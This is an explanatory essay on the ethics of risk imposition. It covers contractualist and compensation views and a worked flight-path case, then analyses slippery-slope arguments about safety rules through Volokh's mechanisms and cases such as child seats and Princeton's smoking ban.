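Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that the ex post view leads to what John Broome called "moral gridlock", in which somebody can veto virtually any action. Scanlon saw this danger and refused to forbid things like air travel, because a principle that did so would be "too confining". Fried replies that this allows modest benefits to many people to outweigh a death, which contractualism was meant to prevent.

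Contractualists often say that a risk is acceptable if people take reasonable precautions. Fried tests this with the example of a stadium that would give spectators $10 million worth of enjoyment a year. If the builders spend $1 million to protect passers-by, four people are expected to die. Spending $10 million would reduce that to two, and $50 billion would reduce it to one. No sum would reduce it to zero. The step from $1 million to $10 million costs $4.5 million for each death prevented, and the next step costs nearly $50 billion for one. Almost everybody would stop at $10 million, as a cost-benefit analyst would. A contractualist could demand more in closer cases, perhaps by borrowing the British rule that requires precautions until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they avert, but that would still weigh one person's life against other people's money.

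Many contractualists combine the two views, giving full weight to a death only when they know who will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm would let a town's ambulances speed if that saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. But she would not let the town build an ambulance that couldn't brake for a pedestrian in its path, even if braking would kill five patients inside. Fried objects that the difference depends only on when someone asks the question. She adds that almost every harm outside philosophers' examples is uncertain in advance, so the compromise leaves nearly all safety policy to cost-benefit reasoning.

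Fried claims that principles which refuse to add up harms would rule out all action. This is true of a strict ex post view but too strong for contractualism in general, because she accepts that an ex ante view can differ from cost-benefit analysis when a risk falls unequally. She thinks such cases are relatively rare, but land-use disputes regularly produce them.

### Looking for a stopping point

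People already judge fault by what someone could have known when they acted. Simons, in *Negligence*, compares judging a careless driver to stopping a videotape at the moment of decision and asking what the driver should have done with the information available then. He also shows that judging this way need not mean simply adding up benefits. Amy speeds to hospital with a child she reasonably believes to be very ill. Beatrice speeds to a business meeting because a delay to a new health scheme might cause several deaths. Amy seems justified and Beatrice doesn't, although Beatrice may expect to save more people.

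James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, defends a fully ex ante contractualism. He separates good aggregation, which public policy can't avoid, from the bad kind, in which one person's serious loss is hidden in a total. Ambulances may break traffic rules because each of us may one day need to reach a hospital quickly, which matters more to each of us than the small added danger. This justification doesn't depend on the total number of lives saved. But on his view, policymakers may add up burdens and benefits only if no individual has a reasonable complaint about the risk that falls on them.

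Johann Frick defends a similar view with the case of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a lame leg. The other gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full protection and a 0.1 per cent chance of none, so about 1,000 children will die. Frick would permit the second because it can offer every child better prospects, and vaccinating a million children is making the same reasonable choice a million times. An ex post contractualist would have to choose the first vaccine, which leaves all million children with a lame leg.

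The ex ante view has awkward results when people know different amounts about their own fates. Sophia Reibetanz imagines 100 labourers in a field that contains one unexploded mine. A bystander can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia by doing so. If the mine is left, one labourer will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each labourer's complaint is 1/100 × 10, or a tenth of the bystander's, so on this view the bystander may walk away. James treats this as an easy rescue, in which each labourer's substantial danger counts without a discount. That gives the right result, but it needs an account of when a danger is substantial.

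Korbinian Rüger makes a related objection, that Frick's view gives identified lives priority over unidentified ones. If doctors learned the name of one child whom the second vaccine would fail, that child could veto it, even though learning the name would not change how many children die.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to avoid making the strength of a person's complaint depend on whether we can name them. He uses cases devised by Michael Otsuka, in which a government must release a hazard over either Florida or California. Bob Johnson will lose his leg if it is released over Florida. Exactly one of 40 million people, who has an undetected genetic weakness, will die if it is released over California. Nobody knows who that person is, so each Californian seems to face only a tiny risk. Steuwer replies that the victim is already a particular person, who would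 be certain to die if the government chose California, and that it must therefore choose Florida.

If a giant roulette wheel would pick the Californian victim at random, then nobody is the victim yet and each person's complaint really is tiny, so Steuwer would permit the release over California. Otsuka would choose Florida in both cases. Steuwer can permit driving because much of what decides who dies on the road has yet to happen. But he would seem to forbid adding a substance to drinking water to prevent headaches if one person with a hidden allergy would certainly die of it. His view also depends on there being real chance in the world. If earlier events already settle every death, each future victim is as fixed as the Californian with the genetic weakness, and his view forbids almost as much as the ex post one, though some accounts of chance would avoid this result.

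Ex ante contractualists may also have to save fewer people. Suppose a health service can lower the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for a million people, or by 1 in 200 for a thousand people in much greater danger. The first programme prevents ten deaths and the second five, but each person in the second group has a far stronger claim. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism captures our intuitions in many conflicts of this kind, though perhaps not all.

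### Paying victims instead of forbidding the risk

Another response is to let people take risks but make them pay for any harm they cause. Robert Nozick examines this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of strong individual rights. He counts people as fully compensated if the payment leaves them no worse off than they would have been without the harm. He asks why a society should forbid anything if wrongdoers could compensate their victims.

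Part of his answer is that if anyone could break another person's arm for a fee, even people who were never attacked would live in fear, and nobody would compensate them for it. This arrangement also gives the whole gain to the person who imposes the harm, whereas a victim who could refuse might bargain for a share.

Nozick doubted that anyone could use a theory of rights to work out how small a risk must be for imposing it to violate nobody's rights. Forbidding every risk would make life impossible, but some dangerous acts frighten people enough to justify a ban even though they usually end harmlessly. He thought a society that bans such acts must compensate the people disadvantaged by the ban. If it forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, it owes that person the cost of taxis, less what running a car would have cost.

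Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, defends the ex post view by appealing to compensation. In the paper's example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a flight path and loses an arm when part of an aircraft falls on him. Ten million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of such an injury, so about ten will be injured. If $500,000 fully makes up for the loss, airlines could pay each victim $500,000 or pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance. The expected cost is $5 million either way.

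Before anyone is hurt, people who care only about average gains and losses have no reason to prefer the $500,000 to 50 cents paid in advance, and cautious people would accept a slightly larger advance payment instead. Ex ante contractualists must then tell Jeb that his 50 cents settled the matter, which Endörfer calls callous. They could answer that Jeb might have bought insurance with the money, but he is unlikely to find a policy for 50 cents. An ex post contractualist can insist on paying the injured. Full compensation removes their objection to air travel, so the flights may continue.

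Endörfer accepts limits to this solution. Nobody may fire a gun at a stranger's legs and then pay compensation, because such conduct is objectionable in itself. Compensation may also cost too much, and it can't make up for death. Where deaths are almost certain, he would permit a risk only if it prevents more harm of comparable weight, as speeding ambulances may do. Otherwise he would forbid it, and he suggests governments perhaps shouldn't set speed limits that are almost certain to cause deaths. His solution therefore covers injuries but does little to show that driving, the original case, is permissible.

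Restricting the ban to near-certain deaths also makes whether an activity is banned depend on how people divide it up. If 300 companies equally shared an activity that kills 30 people a year, each would have only about a 10 per cent chance of killing anyone in a given year, so all of them could continue if each were judged separately.

### A flight path over one district

The approaches differ most when a risk falls on a few people. Suppose an airport can send its flights over a district of 20,000 farmers who never fly, or over the sea. The first route gives each farmer a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed each year, or 0.2 expected deaths a year and six in thirty years. The sea route adds ten minutes to each flight for a million passengers who fly five times a year. Each year, the detour costs each passenger about $18 worth of time and gives each farmer $142 worth of safety, for a total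 cost of about $18.2 million and a total benefit of $2.84 million.

| Approach | Flights over the district | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Permits | The detour costs $91 million for each death prevented |
| Strict ex post contractualism | Forbids | Deaths are almost certain within thirty years |
| Endörfer's ex post view | Forbids, but would permit if debris caused only injuries and the airline paid for them | Money can't make up for a death |
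| Ex ante contractualism (James, Frick) | Forbids unless the farmers receive payment | A farmer's $142 complaint exceeds a passenger's $18 |
| Steuwer's view | Same as the ex ante view if chance decides who dies | No farmer is yet the certain victim |
| Nozick's compensation | Permits if passengers would pay enough to compensate the farmers | The flights can cover what they cost other people |

Ex ante contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis here, although the two gave the same result when 300 million people shared a risk equally. The demand for a detour may still be unreasonable, since the same $18.2 million spent on other precautions might save several people a year. If the only alternative were to close the airport, each passenger would probably lose far more than $142, and the ex ante view would permit the flights.

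Payment is the most attractive answer if the farmers will accept it. Each farmer would need at least $142 a year, and the passengers would rather pay up to about $908 than make the detour. Full compensation in Nozick's sense is only $142, which leaves the passengers with all the gain. Farmers who could refuse the flights could bargain for more.

Some farmers might refuse any sum. Fried considers a similar case where a toxic dump goes to a poor town partly because land there is worth less. She favours giving such towns a veto where the cost to others is manageable, but warns that a veto for every burdened group would soon bring back gridlock. Children in the district can't bargain, so their parents would have to decide whether $142 a year was enough.

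## The slippery-slope argument: how one rule could lead to the next

Someone can care about the farmers under a flight path without wanting to ground every aircraft, because a concern for safety can have consistent limits. But people often go further than their principles require. A council may lower a speed limit to 20 mph for a sensible reason, and a later council that never shared that reason may ban cars. The causal form of the slippery-slope argument is a warning about such sequences.

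### The argument and its test

In premises, it runs:

1. Rule A is tolerable, and may even be good.
2. Adopting A makes it more likely that people will later adopt B.
3. B is bad.
4. So we should refuse A.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a slightly higher chance of something bad can be a price worth paying. If A would do an amount of good *G*, B would do harm *H*, and adopting A raises the probability of B from *p* to *q*, we should refuse A only if

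(*q* − *p*) × *H* > *G*

Suppose A has a benefit of 10 and B a harm of 100, in the same unit. The threshold for the increase in the chance of B is then 10 ÷ 100, or 10 percentage points. Someone who thinks A raises the chance of B from 5 to 12 per cent should support A, while someone who thinks A raises it to 20 per cent should oppose A.

Adopting A can also lower the chance of B. The American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, points out that blocking a modest rule sometimes enrages people who think something must be done. A council that refuses a 20 mph limit after a child's death may then face demands from voters to close the street, so people who fear a closure have a reason to support the limit.

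The test gives strange results when the harm is enormous. If the harm from B is 10,000, an increase of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of B is enough to reject A. Nobody can estimate the chance of a political event that precisely, so anyone could use the test to reject any rule by naming a terrible enough B. Volokh notes that creating a police force could eventually lead to a police state, as it has in some places, and that we accept police forces anyway. A critic therefore has to explain how A would lead to B and why that is likely in the case at hand.

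### Long chains

Many slippery-slope arguments have several steps. A critic of 20 mph limits on side streets might predict that the council will go on to a 20 mph limit everywhere, then 10 mph on side streets, then 10 mph everywhere, then a ban on cars in the centre, and finally a ban throughout the town. If each of these five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching the last is

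0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33 per cent

If the final ban depends on five steps, each 80 per cent likely, its chance of happening is only 33 per cent. A 33-point increase in the chance of a ban would still be enough to refuse A when the benefit is 10 and the harm 100. But 80 per cent is a generous figure for a law that most voters now oppose. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of the final ban is only 3 per cent. Even if there were no chance of a ban without A, each step would need a probability of at least 63 per cent to reach the 10-point increase that would justify refusing A.

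Two points support the critic. A slide that stops halfway can still do harm, and if each step has an 80 per cent chance, there is a 51 per cent chance of getting as far as 10 mph everywhere. The steps may also become more likely as the slide goes on, for instance because each victory strengthens the people who want the next one, so an 80 per cent chance at the start might become 90 per cent later. Multiplying the chances is still correct if each figure is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened.

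### How A could make B more likely

Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will make one you oppose. Critics such as the philosopher Wibren van der Burg argued that a democratic society able to stop now will also be able to stop later. Volokh answers that the people deciding now are not the same as the people deciding later. Voters who want only the first rule may need the votes of people who, once it is in force, would rather go on to a second.

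The simplest way for A to lead to B is by making B cheaper. Volokh imagines a city that considers putting video cameras on its street lamps to deter crime. Twenty per cent of voters oppose any cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive, and 60 per cent want cameras with both. But 30 per cent of each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. The full system would get only 42 per cent of the vote, while plain cameras would pass with 56 per cent. A few years later the city has paid for the cameras, so cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition and archiving pass with 60 per cent. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance, but the people who wanted only plain cameras have helped to bring about the system they like least. Similarly, a city that buys cameras to enforce a 30 mph limit can use them to enforce a 10 mph limit.

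A mild rule may also create pressure for a stricter one because people evade it. Volokh wrote a newspaper article defending cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could wear floppy hats and large sunglasses so nobody could prove who was at the wheel. Voters annoyed by the evasion might then support fining the car's owner regardless of who was driving. Volokh doesn't think owner liability is bad, but he admits he had not thought of this and should have warned readers who would oppose such liability.

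A rule can also change attitudes, because few people have time to study every question and so they treat the law as evidence of what is dangerous or acceptable. Someone who knows nothing about peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, may reasonably infer from the ban on it that experts found it harmful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, a blog version of the article, adds that laws against smoking in public strengthen the norm against it even where officials rarely enforce them. People can infer more from a rule than its authors intended. Some will conclude from red-light cameras only that the government may photograph drivers who are breaking the law. Others will conclude that it may record anything that happens in public, which helps those who want cameras throughout the city.

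People also tend to favour whatever looks like a compromise. In one experiment that Volokh describes, half the participants judged a mid-priced camera a better deal than a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, people favoured the mid-priced one over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, a 15 mph speed limit may look extreme in a town where the limit is 30, but it looks moderate once the limit is 20 and some people are proposing 10.

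Volokh's most important point for safety rules may be that people misjudge whether the first rule has worked. Suppose a town averages four road deaths a year and lowers its speed limit after a year with eight. Even if the new limit has no effect, there is about a 95 per cent chance of fewer than eight deaths the next year, and many residents will credit the limit. Volokh adds that the mistake is worse when people use a measure that leaves out a rule's drawbacks. A count of deaths leaves out the hours lost to slower travel, so each lower limit will seem to have succeeded. A council that judges its rules this way may keep lowering the limit even though none of its members intended to go below 20 mph.

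Some slides may happen because no single step seems worth opposing. Voters care little about small changes, journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh in a series, and anyone who objects to a trivial rule risks looking like an extremist. Volokh thinks this favours whichever side has the more committed supporters. Suppose a council cuts the speed limit from 30 mph by 2 mph every year. On a five-mile drive at the limit, the first cut adds 43 seconds and the tenth, from 12 mph to 10, adds five minutes, so drivers would probably notice well before the end. The mechanism is more convincing where each step adds about the same burden as the last.

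A rule can also change who has political power. Volokh supposes that half of the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half favour it by 75 to 25. The ban has 47.5 per cent support and fails. The legislature then requires new buyers to take a slow and costly safety course, which many existing owners support because it doesn't affect them. Over the years fewer people buy guns, and owners fall to 40 per cent of voters. Support for the ban is now

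0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 75 = 53 per cent

although the views of owners and non-owners are the same as before. Driving could follow the same pattern if low limits made it so tedious that many people gave up their cars and no longer cared what happened to motorists.

Political momentum is different because it depends on how strong a movement seems. Legislators can't measure its strength directly, so they take a victory as a sign that opposing it will be politically risky. In 1991 the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a handgun-control measure that the National Rifle Association (NRA) opposed. Congressman Charles Schumer said the NRA's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. Two years later a *New York Times* editorial said that "the details of the legislation are less important than the momentum." Momentum can also help people who want fewer rules. When New York repealed its state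 prohibition law in 1923, opponents of national Prohibition were encouraged.

The last mechanism is that a middle rule may be hard to administer. California's five-part seat-belt test for children aged 8 to 16 could be such a rule. A police officer can't easily run it at the roadside, and parents will disagree about the results. Officials might come to prefer requiring a booster seat for every child under 16, which would be simpler to enforce. But they could equally simplify the rule by requiring nothing after the age of eight, so the difficulty doesn't by itself push them towards the stricter rule.

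Volokh shows that these mechanisms are possible, but not how often they operate. The percentages in his examples are invented, and he says that the analysis badly needs empirical research that is hard to do. He lists six ways in which registering guns might lead to confiscating them, but finds only two fairly plausible. One is that registration tells the government whose homes to search, and the other is that it could supply the legal grounds for searching them.

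### When some voters like the middle least

Volokh traces several of these slides to a particular pattern of preferences. Suppose a council is deciding what to do about traffic on a shopping street, and the voters form three equal groups. The traders most want to leave the traffic alone, but if driving there is going to get worse anyway, they would rather have a pedestrian square than slow traffic. The residents like slow traffic best, and because they need their cars, they prefer the present traffic to a closed street. The campaigners want the street closed, and slow traffic is their second choice.

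| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | No rule (0) | Ban (B) | Mild rule (A) |
| Residents | Mild rule (A) | No rule (0) | Ban (B) |
| Campaigners | Ban (B) | Mild rule (A) | No rule (0) |

In a vote between the mild rule and no rule, the residents and campaigners outvote the traders, so the council adopts the mild rule. In a later vote between the mild rule and a ban, the traders and campaigners outvote the residents, so the council adopts the ban. Yet the traders and residents, two-thirds of the voters, prefer no rule to a ban and would have defeated the ban if someone had proposed it at the start.

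The traders' preferences are *multi-peaked*, meaning they like both extremes better than the middle. If everybody who wanted no rule preferred a mild rule to a ban, the residents could side with the campaigners to adopt A and then with the traders to stop there. The middle would then be stable, and Volokh agrees that in this case a slide is unlikely among well-informed voters with settled opinions.

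The majority that prefers no rule to a ban could repeal the ban. The mild rule would then win again, and the cycle would repeat. The ban therefore lasts only if something blocks its repeal. Requiring a larger majority for any change wouldn't work, because each vote splits two to one, so a threshold high enough to block repeal would also have stopped the council from adopting the ban. The obstacle must apply only to repeal. For example, the council may already have dug up the road and laid paving, or the chair may refuse to put repeal on the agenda.

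Volokh's own examples have obstacles of this kind. In his version of the camera vote, some voters no longer want to go back because the money has been spent. He also describes judges divided among the same three rankings on whether to allow bans on offensive epithets. They allow a narrow ban and then a broad one, and they can't return to full protection if even one judge who would prefer it feels bound by precedent. In another example, the groups are of unequal size and any change needs 55 per cent of the vote. Voters adopt a weakly enforced marijuana ban by 60 per cent and strict enforcement by another 60 per cent, but repeal gets only 50 per cent.

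How far this applies to safety rules depends on whether many people like the middle option least. For speed limits they probably don't, since almost anyone who wants 30 mph would rather have 20 than 10. This is more likely when the middle option wastes money, treats similar people differently or is easy to evade.

### Vague words and the theories behind rules

Slippery slopes can affect officials and judges as well as voters. Officials and judges have to give reasons for their decisions, and in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Rizzo and Whitman study how accepting one reason makes people more likely to accept others.

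Vague words cause part of the problem. Suppose a town sets a 20 mph limit on streets "near a school", and officials first apply it to streets within 100 metres. Residents of a street 110 metres away argue that ten metres can't make a difference, and the officials agree. A street at 120 metres then has an equally good case, because officials are supposed to treat like cases alike. After forty such decisions, the limit applies to streets up to 500 metres away, which may cover most streets in a town with several schools, even though no single decision was unreasonable. Rizzo and Whitman call this process a *sorites with precedent*, after the ancient puzzle about when a growing collection of grains becomes a heap.

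The slide continues only if officials keep judging similarity in the same way. Rizzo and Whitman observe that an orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because both have the same shape, but an orange isn't like a cigar. Whether two cases are alike depends on a theory about which features matter. If officials ask how many children cross a street, instead of how far it is from the school gate, they have no reason to extend the rule to a street at 110 metres that no children cross.

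The theory used to justify one rule can also lead to new ones. In many rear-end collisions, the driver behind could have prevented the crash more easily than anyone else, so a court might make that driver pay. Rizzo and Whitman explain that one justification for this rule is that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. A judge who adopts the rule for that reason has accepted a theory that applies far beyond rear-end collisions. If carmakers could prevent the same crashes more cheaply by fitting automatic brakes, the theory would favour making carmakers pay. A judge who wanted to settle only rear-end collisions would do better to give a narrower reason.

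Sometimes a rule changes people's incentives, and officials add more rules to deal with the results. Rizzo and Whitman mention price controls on milk, which may lead to price controls on cows. If American regulators required a seat for every infant on an aircraft and more families drove instead, the regulators could face demands for new rules about long car journeys with babies. An official who had considered the risk-risk trade-off in advance would be less likely to adopt the first rule.

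Rizzo and Whitman distinguish a slippery-slope argument from the slide it predicts. A persuasive argument can prevent the slide, either because people reject the first rule or because they adopt it and then watch carefully for the worse one it might lead to. If a rule led to nothing worse, that may be because the critics were wrong or because people listened to them, which makes the historical record harder to interpret.

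### The case against arguing this way

One objection to the slippery-slope argument is that if B is bad, people can refuse it when someone proposes it. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, because the critic of A seems to treat future voters as machines. Volokh's mechanisms explain how people could still adopt B without becoming irrational. Those who later adopt B may have different preferences, lower costs or more votes than the people deciding now.

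Another objection is that if A really leads to something terrible, A should already look like a bad idea, so there is no tempting first step to warn against. This assumes that people can see where A leads, but a slippery-slope argument is usually meant to point out a consequence that A's supporters have missed.

The objection from changing values is harder to answer. If people adopt B in thirty years, they will presumably think it a good idea, and they may be right. Someone who opposed an early law against drunken driving because it might lead to roadside breath tests would have been right about the tests, but most drivers now accept them. The harm *H* is therefore open to dispute. A critic can reasonably say that people's judgement may get worse as well as better, particularly if they judge a rule only by the deaths it prevents. But a critic whose only argument is that people disapprove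 of B today gives B's future supporters no reason to disapprove of it.

In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer emphasised that anyone who makes the argument concedes that the first step differs from the feared result. The critic must then explain why later decision-makers would fail to act on a difference that is plain today. Schauer didn't reject every such argument, and compared people who set rules for themselves to smokers who are trying to stop and keep no cigarettes in the house. He also noted that a slope can often run in both directions. If a council refuses a 20 mph limit because convenience is worth a few deaths, the same reasoning may help someone who wants to raise the limit outside schools. Suppose that adopting the limit adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a harm of 100, and refusing it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a harm of 50.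 The expected harms are 4 and 5, so a critic who mentions only the first gives a misleading picture.

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, argues that people would do better to avoid these arguments in moral and political debate. He says they often protect the status quo, and people who use them may switch from one version to another when challenged. For example, a critic who can't show that a 20 mph limit logically requires a ban may predict one instead, then return to the logical claim when asked for evidence. LaFollette accepts that today's choices shape what people do later, but thinks we can always make the point in another way. This would mean stating how A affects the chance of B and how much that matters, as the test requires. Rizzo and Whitman agree that people usually use slippery-slope arguments to oppose change, though they also find them among civil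 libertarians and on both sides of the abortion debate.

The philosopher David Enoch argues in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001) that using such arguments is itself a slippery slope. Slippery-slope arguments work, he claims, because people are bad at making distinctions and keeping to them. But such people will also be bad at distinguishing good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones. If they accept the good ones, they will end up accepting bad ones too, so they shouldn't use any.

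Enoch's argument is clever but has to pass the same test as any other. Accepting some bad slippery-slope arguments would have to do more harm than heeding the good ones does good, and he needs evidence that people can't tell them apart. His objection also applies to only part of the case for slippery slopes, because Volokh's street cameras make face recognition cheaper even if every voter can tell a plain camera from one that recognises faces.

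### When people find the argument convincing

Psychologists have tested whether people can tell strong slippery-slope arguments from weak ones. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, gave 60 psychology students at Cardiff University four short arguments each, on subjects such as identity cards and voluntary euthanasia. The researchers varied how likely the feared outcome seemed and how bad it was. For example, some students read that legalising euthanasia would lead to "medical murder" and that doctors would struggle to write clear guidelines. Others read that patients would feel their lives were less worthwhile, but that most patients were unconcerned.

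The students rated how convincing each argument was from 0 to 10. They gave higher ratings when the outcome was more likely and when it was worse, and the highest when it was both. This broadly fits the test. But if probability is multiplied by harm, a change in probability should matter more when the harm is greater, and the experiment didn't clearly detect this. Corner and colleagues suspect the experiment was too small.

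A second experiment, with another 60 students, tested how a decision about one case changes the next. The students read that areas of Finland could receive protected status, which would stop house-building, if they had an unusually high number of large animal species. Areas with 224 and 259 species had already qualified, and areas with 114 and 149 had not. The students then judged an area with 179. Of the 15 students who learned that an area with 194 species had also qualified, 11 said that the new area should qualify too. When the extra area had 218 species instead, none of 15 did.

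An area with 179 species is closer to 194 than to 149, but closer to 149 than to 218. Admitting a borderline case therefore moved the boundary of the category. Other students read the same facts presented as a warning to house-builders that protecting the first area would lead to protecting the next. Their average rating of the warning was 4 when the first area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. They found the warning more convincing when protecting the first area was more likely to lead to protecting the next, which is some evidence against Enoch.

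Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) report three more experiments in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*. People were more likely to put the first and last steps in the same category when the two were similar. That makes a slide from a 20 mph limit to 18 mph more believable than one from 20 mph to a ban on cars. A critic can reply that a ban would come after many small steps, but would then need to estimate the probability of each one.

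These students were told how likely the outcome was, or at least why it might happen. People judging a real proposal have to work that out for themselves, and they may let their politics decide. Haigh, Wood and Stewart, in *Slippery slope arguments imply opposition to change*, found that people who hear such an argument infer that the speaker opposes the proposal. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, studied ideological differences in this kind of thinking. They used ChatGPT to classify more than 57,000 comments in online political forums and found slippery-slope reasoning more often in conservative forums than in liberal ones, according to PsyPost's *Conservatives are more prone to slippery slope thinking*. Comments that used it also tended to get more approval from other users. These findings suggest who finds the argument attractive, but they don't show whose predictions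 are accurate.

### Ways to stop at A

People who want A but not B can try to make B less likely, and the best method depends on how A would lead to B. If A might make B cheaper, they can keep B expensive. Volokh suggests, for example, that a city could buy cameras that don't work with face-recognition software. If they fear that voters will misjudge A's success, they can insist on a sound method of evaluation while A is still under debate and they have bargaining power. For a speed limit, that would mean measuring journey times and injuries as well as deaths.

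An expiry date, often called a sunset clause, makes a rule lapse unless legislators renew it. In the shopping-street example, if the ban lapsed after five years, the traders and residents could end it by voting against renewal, even if the chair refused to schedule a vote on repeal. The ban would also do less harm. If a permanent ban does a harm of 100, spread evenly over the years and discounted at 7 per cent a year, the first five years account for about 29. If the mild rule has a benefit of 10, refusing it would then be justified only if it raised the probability of the ban by about 35 percentage points, rather than 10. However, the clause has to apply to the ban, and a council that limits only its own mild rule cannot control what a later council passes. An expiry date also does little about paving that the council has already laid.

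A bright line is a limit that leaves little room for interpretation, such as "within 100 metres of a school gate" instead of "near a school". It prevents the sorites argument, because residents at 110 metres can no longer argue that their street is also "near a school". Rizzo and Whitman list an arbitrary stopping rule of this kind among their remedies. The line will sometimes be in the wrong place, as when a dangerous crossing lies at 105 metres. Volokh adds that an arbitrary line may not persuade later judges, who might keep the principle and drop the limit. A line probably lasts longer when there is a reason to have one somewhere, even if there is none for its exact position.

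Constitutional limits are stronger, because a simple majority can't remove them. Volokh argues that they can make modest rules easier to pass. If courts protected a limited right to own guns, voters who feared confiscation could support registration with less risk. But he warns that the right might also change attitudes and lead judges to strike down the modest rules too. In 2008, five years after he wrote, the US Supreme Court recognised an individual right to own guns. Gun-rights groups continued to oppose registration, and in 2022 the Court struck down New York's requirement that people show a special need before carrying a handgun in public. Both the reassurance and the danger seem to depend on how broadly people expect the courts to interpret the right.

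Without a credible stopping point, voters may reject a good rule A because they fear it will lead to B. Volokh calls this the *slippery slope inefficiency*. Suppose that 60 of every 100 voters think a 20 mph limit is a good idea, but 15 of them vote against it because they fear it will lead to a ban on cars. The limit fails by 45 to 55. Suppose also that the limit's benefit is 10, the harm of a ban is 100, and the limit would have raised the chance of a ban by only 3 percentage points. The town has then given up a benefit of 10 to avoid an expected harm of 3.

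The 15 voters can't easily estimate the chance of a ban, so they may look at who is proposing the limit and oppose it if the same people have said that they want cars off the streets. Volokh thinks this rule of thumb can be rational, though it makes political debate nastier. He suggests that opponents of owner liability could have agreed to red-light cameras in return for a clause forbidding owner liability. A later legislature could repeal the clause, but it would have to do so openly. Supporters of a 20 mph limit could offer a similar clause forbidding lower limits, which those who secretly hoped for a ban would find awkward to vote for.

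## How far safety rules have in fact expanded

Voters who fear that a 20 mph limit will lead to a ban on cars can look at what happened after earlier safety rules rather than guess at the motives of the limit's supporters, though such comparisons are easy to do badly.

Suppose that 1,000 towns adopt a mild rule and 50 of them later adopt a harsh one. Someone who looks only at those 50 towns will find that a mild rule came first every time, and may conclude that mild rules lead to harsh ones, even though the other 950 towns went no further. A fair test therefore has to include every place that adopted a mild rule.

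Even the 50 towns that went on to the harsh rule might have adopted it without the mild one. If 30 of another 1,000 towns went straight to the harsh rule, the mild rule appears to have raised the chance from 3 per cent to 5 per cent. The true effect is probably smaller, because towns that adopt a mild rule were probably already more worried about the danger. Changing opinion can cause both rules, and in that case refusing the mild rule would not have prevented the harsh one.

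### Child seats

American car seat laws seem to be a clear case of a slippery slope. Tennessee's law, which took effect in 1978, covered children under four. Fillmore and colleagues report that nearly every state had a law by 1985 and that New Hampshire was the last to pass one, in 1994. In eleven states, the first law covered only babies under one. The median age limit has since risen from three to eight, and Nickerson and Solomon found no reductions in the limits up to 2017.

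These cases are not a biased selection, since they include every state. If each of the 50 states had changed its limit once, independently of the others, and increases and cuts were equally likely, the chance of 50 increases would be about 1 in a million billion. But the states copied one another and heard the same advice from paediatricians, and from 2005 Congress offered grants to states that required booster seats, so the 50 histories may be little more evidence than one.

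It is also unclear whether the early laws caused the later ones. They could have made the next step cheaper, because a family that already owns a seat only has to keep using it. However, most of the increases came after the mid-1990s, in states whose first laws were between a few years and nearly two decades old. That timing suggests a common cause, such as new advice about how badly adult belts fit small children. Checking whether the states that acted first also raised their limits first would be a better test, but nobody seems to have done it.

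It is easier to explain why the rules have not been cut. Nickerson and Solomon point out that a child's death in a crash is a dramatic event, while hardly anyone sees a couple decide against a third baby. A federal agency has the job of reducing road deaths, but none has the job of raising the birth rate. Parents who dislike the rules also stop caring about them within a few years, when their children outgrow the seats.

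### Smoking

Volokh's best-known example comes from Princeton, New Jersey. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes a September 1993 newspaper report in which Sandra Starr, vice-chairwoman of the local health commission, said there was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places. She said the commission was concerned about children's access to cigarette machines. In June 2000 the same commission banned smoking in all indoor public places. The only exceptions were homes, tobacco shops and separately ventilated hotel rooms, according to the case history on the legal site Leagle.

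Starr may have been sincere but could not bind the people who held office seven years later. The example is less tidy, though, because a judge overturned the ban on 29 August 2000, after the National Smokers Alliance and three local restaurants and bars sued. The judge did so because state law already governed smoking, as The Daily Princetonian's *Health commission may appeal overturning of smoking ban* (2000) reports. The commission then asked for a state law that would let towns pass such bans. Both sides doubted it would pass soon, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Passage of statewide law unlikely, say both sides of smoking-ban debate* (2000).

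In 2006 New Jersey banned smoking in indoor public places, except on casino floors. It did so even for towns that had never restricted cigarette machines, so Princeton's 1993 rule on the machines was not necessary for the ban. In January 1993 the EPA had classified second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer, and news of that finding reached every town.

In Ohio, too, a legal barrier lasted several years before public opinion overcame it. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that local health boards could not ban smoking in all public places, because the legislature had exempted bars and restaurants. Campaigners told the Los Angeles Times, in *Ohio's Top Court Bars Local Smoking Bans in All Public Places*, that they would take the issue to the voters, who approved a statewide ban in 2006.

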